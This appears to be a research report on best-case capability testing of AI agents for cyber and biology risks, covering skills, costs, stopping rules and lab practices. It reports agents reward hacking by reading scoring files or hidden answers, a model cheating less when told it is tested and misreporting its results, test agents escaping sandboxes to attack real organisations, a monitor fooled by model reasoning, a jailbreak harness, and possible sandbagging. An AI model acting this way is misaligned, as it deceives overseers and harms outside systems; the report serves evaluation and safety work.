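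Withholding a new model from release prevents very little if an outsider can do equally well with the toolkit and an older model, but it could prevent a lot if the toolkit is useless without the new model.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to how much they contribute to its results. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated hacking systems, compared two versions of an agent called CyberStrike. The version with 115 tools completed 58 challenges and the version with 30 completed 55, which suggests that the model and harness mattered more than the size of the toolset, at least on the easier challenges. A tester has to remove or replace parts of the setup to find out how much each contributes, and few researchers do. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, 26% of the papers it assessed included ablations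 and only 9% compared their agent with a plain language model.

### When the agent games the scorer

Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring program instead of doing the intended work. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking. METR usually measures time horizons at 50% reliability, rather than the 80% that AISI uses.

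In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review those attempts and decide their scores.

The next case was harder to resolve. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

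| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard method counts the attempts as failures, which may give too low a figure because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

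In a hacking test, some rule-breaking is evidence of real ability. An agent that breaks in through a flaw the tester overlooked might find similar flaws in a real network, but one that reads the scoring program's files has exploited something that no real network contains. If a shortcut wouldn't exist outside the test, the tester learns the most by closing it and running the attempt again.

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat, so ranking them by raw score can also put them in the wrong order. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, found reward hacking in 0.8% of tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

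A low cheating rate may partly reflect that the model knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task's prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. In some other attempts, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest work by mistake. Reviewers should therefore check the work itself rather than the agent's account of it.

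If an expert or an optimiser writes a skill from successful attempts, and an agent cheated in some of them, the skill may teach the same trick to every later agent that uses it. The tester should remove those attempts before anyone writes a skill from them.

### Could the threat actor find the skill?

A tester can put exactly the right skill in front of the agent, but an outsider may have to find it among two million others. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* measured the difference on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

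| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own skills, with instructions to load them | 55.4% |
| The benchmark's own skills, loaded only if the agent chose to | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent found in the collection, with the benchmark's skills added to it | 40.1% |
| Whatever the agent found in the collection alone | 38.4% |
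| None | 35.4% |

The right skills added 20 points when the agent had to load them, while searching the public collection added only three. Two weaker models did slightly worse with the skills they found in the public collection than with no skills. Finding the skills was not the only difficulty, since Claude loaded all of the right skills in just 49% of attempts even when they were installed.

Similar skills are especially hard to tell apart. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang and colleagues report that the top choice was the right skill 70.5% of the time in a pool of five similar skills, but only 53.4% in a pool of 100. Yet as the pool grew, agents in Codex used the designated skill less consistently and still completed more tasks, rising from 35.4% to 42.0%, which suggests that related skills can help too.

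An outsider may also struggle to tell when a skill hurts performance. Zhang and Long simulated a user who tries each task with and without skills, then keeps whichever did better. This seemed to beat always using the skills by 5.5 points when scored on the same attempts, but it did 1.7 points worse on fresh attempts. A tester who assumes that an outsider always makes the right choice will overestimate what the outsider can do.

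These obstacles may not last. When Claude could try a task and rewrite the skills it had found, its pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to its score when the right skills were already installed, but only if the collection contained those skills. Search is also improving. *SkillSeek* (2026) describes other researchers' search program, which reads the full text of about 80,000 skills and ranks a correct one first 74% of the time.

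In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure this gap across four harnesses and a pool of 11 models. Each agent will attempt the tasks with no skill, with a supplied skill, and with a library from which it must choose a skill. They have not yet published results. They call the supplied-skill condition an upper bound rather than realistic use, but it is an upper bound only for that particular skill.

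### What did people achieve with AI help?

Human trials test ordinary use more directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for UK AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks.

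AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Half the participants with AI access also ran into refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

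When Sperisen and colleagues had Claude Code attempt the same challenges, it solved them all for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and did little except deal with processes that had stopped responding. The trial's participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves, while Claude Code ran the commands and reacted to the results. A specialist in 2025 could have built a harness that did the same, and the trial would have suggested that this was beyond most amateurs, but within months anyone could install a product that did it.

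AI may be slower to change physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices for eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

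The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures.

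How people used the models probably explains some of the shortfall. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Better prompts might therefore have helped little without a way to teach manual technique. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models or tools built around them could do more.

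AI helped much more on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. A novice who let the model do the work would have matched the model's score without learning anything.

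Experience may matter more when the AI is an agent that needs supervision. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained much more from agents than less skilled ones did. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so those that used them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

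### Control runs that show where the credit belongs

Control runs can separate the contributions of the model, the toolkit and the expert. In an invented example, a tester gives a new model an expert-written skill and a public hacking toolkit, then has it attempt 50 held-out tasks four times each. The agent passes 144 of 200 attempts, or 72%, but reviewers find that it read the scoring program's files in 16 of the passes. Counting those as failures would give 64%. The tester instead blocks access to the files and reruns the 16 attempts. The agent passes six, so the corrected score is 134 of 200, or 67%.

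The tester then runs four controls on the same tasks, with the same review for cheating:

| Setup | Pass rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| New model, toolkit and expert's skill | 67% |
| New model with only a command line | 12% |
| Simple script that runs the toolkit in a fixed order | 30% |
| Older public model, toolkit and expert's skill | 52% |
| New model, toolkit and amateur's skill | 44% |

The script contains no language model, so the toolkit alone accounts for 30%. The model with only a command line reaches 12%. Even if those successes never overlap, they total 42%, so at least 25 points depend on combining the model with the toolkit or skill. A better script might score higher, so the tester should let the script's author revise it on the development tasks.

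With the same skill and toolkit, the older model reaches 52%, so releasing the new model would add about 15 points for an actor who already had both. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 25 points. But the expert wrote the skill while watching the new model fail, so it may suit the older model less well and exaggerate the difference. Revising the skill for the older model would make the comparison fairer.

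The tester should also check that the run without skills really has none. Zhang and Long report that the benchmark's maintainers had extracted the prompts from six such runs, and that in four of them the OpenHands harness listed 48 built-in skills. Comparing against a baseline that already includes skills can understate how much skills contribute.

For the last control, someone who matches the threat actor writes the skill, with the same time, money, public skills and AI help the actor would have. Several people should each write one, because the most capable amateur matters more than the average one. If their best score is 44%, that is a reasonable estimate of what such an actor could do today. The expert's 67% is too high an estimate for today, but it shows what the same actor could do once someone publishes an equally good skill.

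## What does the work cost, and when should a tester stop?

A best-case test can cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing and probably more in expert time. It can also do damage. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI all reported that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Researchers have not agreed on how much testing is enough, but showing that a model is safe takes far more work than showing that it is dangerous.

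### Expert labour

In 2024, METR hoped that a small team, once set up and experienced, could follow its elicitation guidelines within a month. It warned that finding and correcting an agent's failures during the final test could still take a lot of labour. At an invented rate of $1,000 per person per day, four people working 20 days each would cost $80,000. That excludes setup time. METR's estimate also predates the skill format, so it does not cover experts who write skills or amateurs who write them for comparison.

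Automated search can do some of the writing. *Retrieval-Augmented Skill Optimization via Cross-Harness Adaptation* (2026) compares the cost of five search methods, all using GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. A search cost between $0.43 and $2.75 on three benchmarks, and between $10.28 and $41.03 on the fourth, a simulated online shop. One of the methods, SkillOpt, raised the score on the spreadsheet benchmark from 44.4% to 57.0% for $2.24.

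These tasks are short, and each search ran the agent 114 to 400 times. If a run cost $10, as a long hacking attempt might, that many runs would cost $1,140 to $4,000. The searches also needed 57 to 120 tasks with automatic scoring. For a harmful ability, experts may have to build the tasks and scoring programs themselves, so automation saves less labour than one would expect from the prices.

Testers can spread the cost of improving a search procedure by reusing it across many tasks. Tao and colleagues improved their optimiser once and used it on 83 tasks, so the improvement added less than 15% to the cost of each search.

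### Computing

AISI worked with Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, to measure the cost of long hacking attempts. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs, which were limited to 1,000 turns, cost less than $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

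A single run is therefore cheap, but a test needs many. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe an evaluation with 107 tasks, five runs per task and a budget of 50 million tokens per run. Using AISI's average price, the bill would be roughly:

| Skill sets tested | Runs | Maximum tokens | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 535 | 26.75 billion | $5,350 |
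| Six | 3,210 | 160.5 billion | $32,100 |

If every run cost $60, the six sets would come to $192,600. AISI's prices come from models released up to November 2025, so a newer model could cost more or less.

The tester can save money by choosing among the six sets on development tasks. Trying each set three times on 20 of these tasks takes 360 runs. Running the best set and a no-skill baseline on all 107 held-out tasks takes another 1,070 runs. The total is 1,430 runs, or $14,300, and each additional control on all the held-out tasks adds $5,350.

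Shorter runs can answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, so short runs are a poor substitute for longer ones when the tester wants to know the most a model can do.

### What does one success cost?

An attacker can pay for many failures if one success is valuable enough. Irregular therefore proposed measuring

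cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. An attacker who spends $200 on 20 runs has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% chance takes 59 runs, or $590. A skill that raised the success rate to 20% and the price of a run to $12 would cut the average cost of a success to $60.

Testers should do this calculation separately for each task. An agent with an average pass rate of 5% might always succeed on one task in 20 and never on the others, in which case retrying would not help.

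The model with the cheapest tokens may not give the cheapest successes. *OpenRUA* (2026) compares models on robot-control tasks:

| Model | Pass rate | Median turns per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.0% | 301 | $93.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5% | 103 | $18.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.0% | 73 | $11.20 |

Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the three models, but it took more turns and failed more often. A tester who assumes that an attacker with little money will use the model with the cheapest tokens may therefore overestimate the cost of an attack.

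AISI also suggests using cost per success to choose a token budget. The cost starts high because few short attempts succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as hopeless attempts run for longer. These invented figures have that shape:

| Token budget | Cost per run | Pass rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1.50 | 1% | $150 |
| 20 million | $5 | 10% | $50 |
| 50 million | $10 | 16% | $62.50 |
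| 100 million | $18 | 20% | $90 |

Successes are cheapest at 20 million tokens, but the agent's pass rate there is half what it reaches at 100 million. Stopping at 20 million gives a good estimate of what attacks would cost, but it understates what the agent can do. The higher pass rate matters because an attacker who expects to steal a fortune will willingly pay $90.

### When a test reaches real systems

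On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

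In the most serious incident, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

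Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is not very reassuring, because the danger depends on how each environment is set up, and a single faulty exercise produced four of the six runs.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had mostly blamed the test setup, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that they were reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 attempt with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

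Testers can also take this risk knowingly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that UK AISI reported in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

A best-case test makes such accidents more dangerous. To measure what the model can do, the tester switches off safeguards against misuse and gives the agent the strongest attack tools available and plenty of time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. An agent with a toolkit like Incalmo could probably have compromised many more machines in that time.

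The tester should check every route out of the environment before the first run and block any that the test doesn't need. The prompt should state which systems the agent may attack, and exercises should not use the names of real companies. Environments from outside suppliers need the same checks.

A person or program should also watch the network live and be able to cut the connection. Relying on what the agent writes about its own actions is risky. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

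An accident can cost more than containment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and METR's independent investigation was due to last at least eight weeks.

### Guarding the skills

A strong skill for a harmful task is dangerous even without the agent that used it in the test, because it may be only a few pages of text that anyone can copy and use with another model. If it leaks, a score that overstated what the threat actor could do may become accurate, because the actor could then use the same skill.

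Testers should keep these files on restricted machines and log who opens them. Rejected skills need the same protection, and so do transcripts, because they contain the text of any skill the agent opened. When the model runs on another company's servers, the tester should also find out whether that company keeps a copy of the text.

Secrecy makes the result harder to check, because outsiders can't look for leaked answers or try to improve the skills. The tester can still publish the scores, the token budget, the number of skill sets, and the skill writers' expertise and hours worked. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. A trusted reviewer can then inspect the originals. Anthropic took a similar approach to its incidents by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript and giving METR wide access to others.

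### How much effort is too much?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's position that a test should estimate what a motivated attacker could get from a model with a comparable amount of work. Elicitation has no clear end point, because there is always some further way to improve the result. To be safe, a developer could put in more work than the attacker would, in both quality and hours. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety, and they leave open how much elicitation is appropriate.

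They also recognise that doing too little is risky, because someone may discover a stronger technique after the release. They cite, for example, work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times.

A rough calculation can help with this decision. More testing is worth paying for if

p × L > C

where C is the cost of the extra work, p is the chance that it reveals a danger in time to change the developer's decision, and L is the harm that the change would prevent. If another month costs $100,000 and has a 2% chance of changing the decision, the harm prevented must be worth more than $5 million. An ability that could help someone kill thousands of people clears that bar easily, while one that makes petty fraud slightly faster may not.

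The calculation also partly supports DeepMind's view. If the developer has already decided to apply the strongest safeguards, no test result will change that decision, so p is close to zero and the money would be better spent on the safeguards. The same is true if the best score is still far below the danger level after several serious attempts. If the score is just below that level and the developer plans to release the model with few restrictions, putting in more effort than an attacker would is well worth the cost.

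Shah and colleagues recommend extra effort at a later stage, when a red team tests safeguards. They give the team advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might work much harder than the team. The same reasoning applies to a capability test when a low score is the main reason for having few safeguards.

### Four stopping rules

| Rule | The tester stops when | It fails when |
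|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A set number of days, runs or tokens is used up | The agent is still improving at that point |
| Actor's resources | The team has matched the threat actor's expertise, time and money | The tester misjudges the actor, or the actor's options improve |
| Flattening | More tokens or new skills hardly raise the score | The harness or a gap in the authors' knowledge causes the plateau |
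| Threshold | The score reaches the danger level | The score never gets there, or gets there through luck or cheating |

A fixed token budget keeps costs predictable and makes models easy to compare. An agent that often runs out of tokens won't necessarily solve more tasks with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint international exercise in which one model hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. In AISI's tests, however, newer models solved more tasks with extra tokens. To find out whether a larger budget would help, the tester has to raise the limit on at least some tasks.

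A tester who matches the actor's resources can learn what the test is meant to find out, but the match doesn't last. AISI points out that more people can afford larger token budgets as prices fall. A test that matched an amateur's $500 budget in January may be too small by December. Few testers could match a state's resources at all.

Under the flattening rule, a tester stops when a larger budget no longer improves the results. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to find by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing as the budget rises. In their study, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, which excludes most lucky successes.

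By their convention, a curve is flat if it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In a test of ordinary size, this result is very sensitive to chance. With 535 runs, one extra success during the last doubling of the budget gives a gain of about 0.6 points per tenfold increase, which counts as flat, but two give about 1.2, which doesn't. A tester should therefore look for a plateau over several doublings.

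McFadyen and colleagues also warn that time limits, caps on turns and poor memory management can produce a false plateau. Before stopping, the tester should try another harness and bring in a skill author with a different background.

A danger threshold can save a lot of money, because the tester may have little reason to keep looking for a better skill once the model has reached it. But trying many skill sets makes a false alarm likely. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate, the agent's true pass rate is 45% with each of six skill sets, and the tester makes 100 independent attempts with each. The chance that at least one set scores 50% or more is about 70%. The tester should therefore retest the winning skill set on fresh tasks, review the result for cheating and confirm that the threat actor could obtain the skills. If higher scores would call for stricter safeguards, the tester should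 keep testing to find out how far above the threshold the model is.

### Why clearing a model takes more work

A tester needs only one reliable skill set to flag a model. If an agent succeeds in 20% of attempts at $10 each, the first success will cost about $50 on average, and a few hundred dollars more will confirm it.

To clear the same model, the tester has to show that success is rare with every skill set the actor could use. Even for one set and one task, it takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. At $10 per run, that costs $3,000. Testing six sets this way costs $18,000, and the model could still succeed more often with a seventh.

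A tester can sensibly start with the strongest existing skills at a full token budget and check whether the score crosses the threshold. If it does, the tester confirms the result and stops. If it doesn't, they write and search for better skills until they have at least matched the actor's resources and the scores have levelled off. If the money runs out before then, they should report the score as a lower bound and not clear the model.

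## What do AI companies and public testers do today?

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities in 2026, it gave the agent strong tools and long runs. OpenAI doesn't mention any skills written for the agent in its account of the hacking and self-improvement tests. In the hardest hacking tests, it forbade its experts to give the model any knowledge or ideas. The results are therefore good evidence of what the model can do alone, but weaker evidence of what a well-prepared outsider could do with it.

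### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

In a playbook published in May 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what a test is meant to show, because the right harness depends on that purpose.

| Claim | Appropriate harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task (strong elicitation) | The strongest credible one, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort allowed, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for such a user |
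| One model outperforms another (controlled comparison) | One harness for all models, or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The shared tasks, scoring and budget, and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack (safeguard testing) | Whatever supports the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The safeguards, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

A tester who uses best-case skills is making the first kind of claim. If the spectrometer tester ran one model with the chemist's skill and another without it, they couldn't reliably tell from the scores which model was better. OpenAI asks testers who compare differently optimised setups to label the result a comparison of whole systems.

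OpenAI cites METR's work on time horizons as an example of a good fixed setup. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for every model in a batch. When it enlarged the set of tasks and changed the underlying software, it retested models under the new setup. This makes the scores comparable, but a standard harness can still lack something that one of the models needs.

The most thorough approach would be to build a harness for each task and model, but OpenAI considers this impractical for now. It asks capability testers to at least run its models in Codex, the agent software its customers use. Subscribers have Codex from the first day, so a test in a more basic harness could underestimate what even an outsider can do without adding anything to Codex. Codex alone is still well short of a best-case setup. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 13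 points when given SkillsBench's own skills.

OpenAI wants reports to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest budget the tester can manage. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover every way a score can understate an agent's ability, because a score that has stopped rising with the budget can still jump when somebody writes a better skill.

The playbook's best example of testers building tools an attacker could use comes from safeguard testing. UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. The team then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern, preserved it from turn to turn, and applied it to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The harness was designed to overcome refusals rather than a lack of ability, but the reason for building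 it is the same as for a best-case skill, which is that a real attacker could build one too. OpenAI warns that giving testers too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

### Lower bounds that can clear a model

OpenAI relies on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its own decisions. The second version, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it could create a new kind of threat. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach when explaining how its practices fit new Californian and European rules.

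OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. This means testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best harnesses available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also means fine-tuning the model.

The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because harnesses and methods keep improving. The playbook, however, lists estimating a ceiling as one possible aim of a test. The two are compatible if the playbook's ceiling covers what a particular actor can achieve at the time of the test, while the framework covers everything people might achieve later.

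The framework is less clear about low scores. Each automated test has an indicative threshold, set in advance, and a score that crosses it suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. If no score crosses its threshold, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action, even though OpenAI itself regards such scores as lower bounds. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty about elicitation into account, but it doesn't specify how large an allowance to make.

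### What did GPT-6 Astra have to work with?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the equipment for many of its tests.

| Test | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a hardened browser and an operating system | Codex, web access, up to 64 subagents, source code, debuggers and similar tools | Working exploits for both |
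| ExploitBench (exploiting 41 known browser-engine flaws) | Source code, a description of each flaw, the patch that fixed it, and debugging tools | 100% |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will package successfully | 5,000 labelled examples, Python and web search | 0.528 (threshold 0.600) |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | Python, sequence-analysis tools and specialised biology models | 13.13 (threshold 9.40, lower is better) |

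The first two tests helped show that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the first model the company has placed at that level. That verdict didn't require finding the upper limit of Astra's abilities, because a working exploit proves the ability even if the agent might have done better with extra help.

The biology results need more caution, because a low score there suggests that the model lacks a dangerous ability. On the virus-shell test, a simple program scores 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, which is 0.072 below the threshold. A skill written by a protein engineer might have closed that gap or had no effect. OpenAI reports no run with such a skill and describes the threshold as preliminary.

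In the browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI let experts supervise the model only for safety and to validate its work. OpenAI acknowledges that in most research of this kind, a person suggests ideas, points the agent at promising parts of the software and steers it away from dead ends. It excluded this help to find out what the model could do on its own. The agent took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

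An attacker has no reason to follow the rule against expert help. The rule made little difference to Astra's rating because the model succeeded anyway, but a weaker model might fail alone and succeed with two pages of an expert's advice. The framework's definition of Critical refers to a "tool-augmented model" working without human intervention, so it clearly allows tools, but it is less clear whether advice written before the run would count as intervention. If a future model fails this test, OpenAI should repeat it with expert-written skills before concluding that an attacker would fail too.

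Test results can depend heavily on the setup and the choice of target. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's own experts did. The targets differed, and Irregular's agents had no public internet access, so it is unclear what caused the different results. Someone who had seen only Irregular's result could easily have underestimated what Astra can do.

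The closest thing to a skill appears in one of the self-improvement tests, where Astra had to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware and received reference materials along with the development tools. OpenAI doesn't describe running the test without those materials, so it's unknown how much they helped.

Two other self-improvement tests used less than the strongest available setup. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has five hours to improve a small open model, half the time allowed in the full benchmark. For a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI produced strong solutions with a harness that uses extra computing power, then ranked solutions made without the harness against them. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but the solutions from the stronger harness matter more for estimating the most an agent can do.

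OpenAI was more careful about refusals. On a test about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out refused questions, the model refused about 24% of them:

1 − 48.4 / 63.5 ≈ 0.24

Both scores are above OpenAI's 36.4% threshold. For some of the Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI also ran a version of the model trained not to refuse. That version scored higher on one test (0.45 against 0.42) and lower on another (0.35 against 0.40), so removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. On the second test, OpenAI reported the higher score, as a tester looking for the best performance should.

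Reading transcripts also revealed a leak in a test that OpenAI has since retired. The model had to find which proteins in each group of five would bind to a target, and was not told that exactly one would. The name of a setting in the test environment included the words "single_true", and some earlier versions of the model worked out the number from that name.

### Anthropic and the public testers

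Anthropic's experiments with the Incalmo toolkit came closer to a best-case test, though its 2025 follow-up paired the toolkit only with the older model. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it reported. This comparison is useful for tracking progress, but it does not by itself show what an attacker with better skills could get from either model.

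Google DeepMind says it aims to match a motivated attacker's effort, which would often require written skills. But that aim isn't evidence of which skills its testers actually supply, and the promise of the best tools in the safety framework quoted earlier has the same limitation. Readers still need to know who chose the tools and what else they tried.

Outside testers may have little time to write skills or tools. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access to the model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The assessment took 15 weekdays, while the European Commission considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In the spectrometer example, writing and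 testing one skill took up to ten business days.

SecureBio did have access to the versions of the model it needed. One had no biological safeguards, another had only the safeguards trained into the model, and others had the full set used in public. Comparing them lets a tester tell whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. With this access, SecureBio also found that an early version with the outer safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every such request in the test.

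UK AISI tested the same model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the safeguards on.

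In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyber attacks and High for biological and chemical risks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's scores had fallen slightly on the tests for the High level in biology. He worries that it may have recognised the tests and held back, though he thinks it probably doesn't deserve the Critical rating. Testing the model with better skills would not settle whether it held back.

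Some tests are also unsuited to a best-case skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model must invent a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. The evaluators grade the method's accuracy and novelty separately. A skill that supplied the method might raise the accuracy, but the novelty grade would no longer measure the model's own ability to invent one.

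### What should a report disclose?

OpenAI's playbook recommends disclosing the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as cheating. It doesn't specifically recommend disclosing the setups that testers rejected, or the expertise and working hours of the people who built them. Readers need this information to judge how thoroughly the testers searched for better skills.

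The spectrometer tester could give a fuller account in one table. The token figures are new and, like the rest of the example, invented.

| What to disclose | Spectrometer example | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | A chemistry graduate who can't program, with a $200 subscription and two weeks | Whom the score is about |
| Authors and hours | One chemist with years of experience, working for up to ten days | Whether the author could outdo the actor |
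| Skills tried | Five sets, which passed 21 to 55 of 71 development tasks | How wide the search was |
| Skills rejected, and why | A public skill passed 21 tasks, but the agent opened it in only nine attempts | Whether the tester missed an easy fix |
| Budget | 2 million tokens per attempt, with no new successes after 1 million | Whether more tokens would probably help |
| Results with and without skills | 76% and 26%, on 25 held-out tasks with four attempts each | How much the score depends on the skills |
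| Remaining failures | 13 of 24 involved mixtures of dyes | Where a better skill might raise the score |
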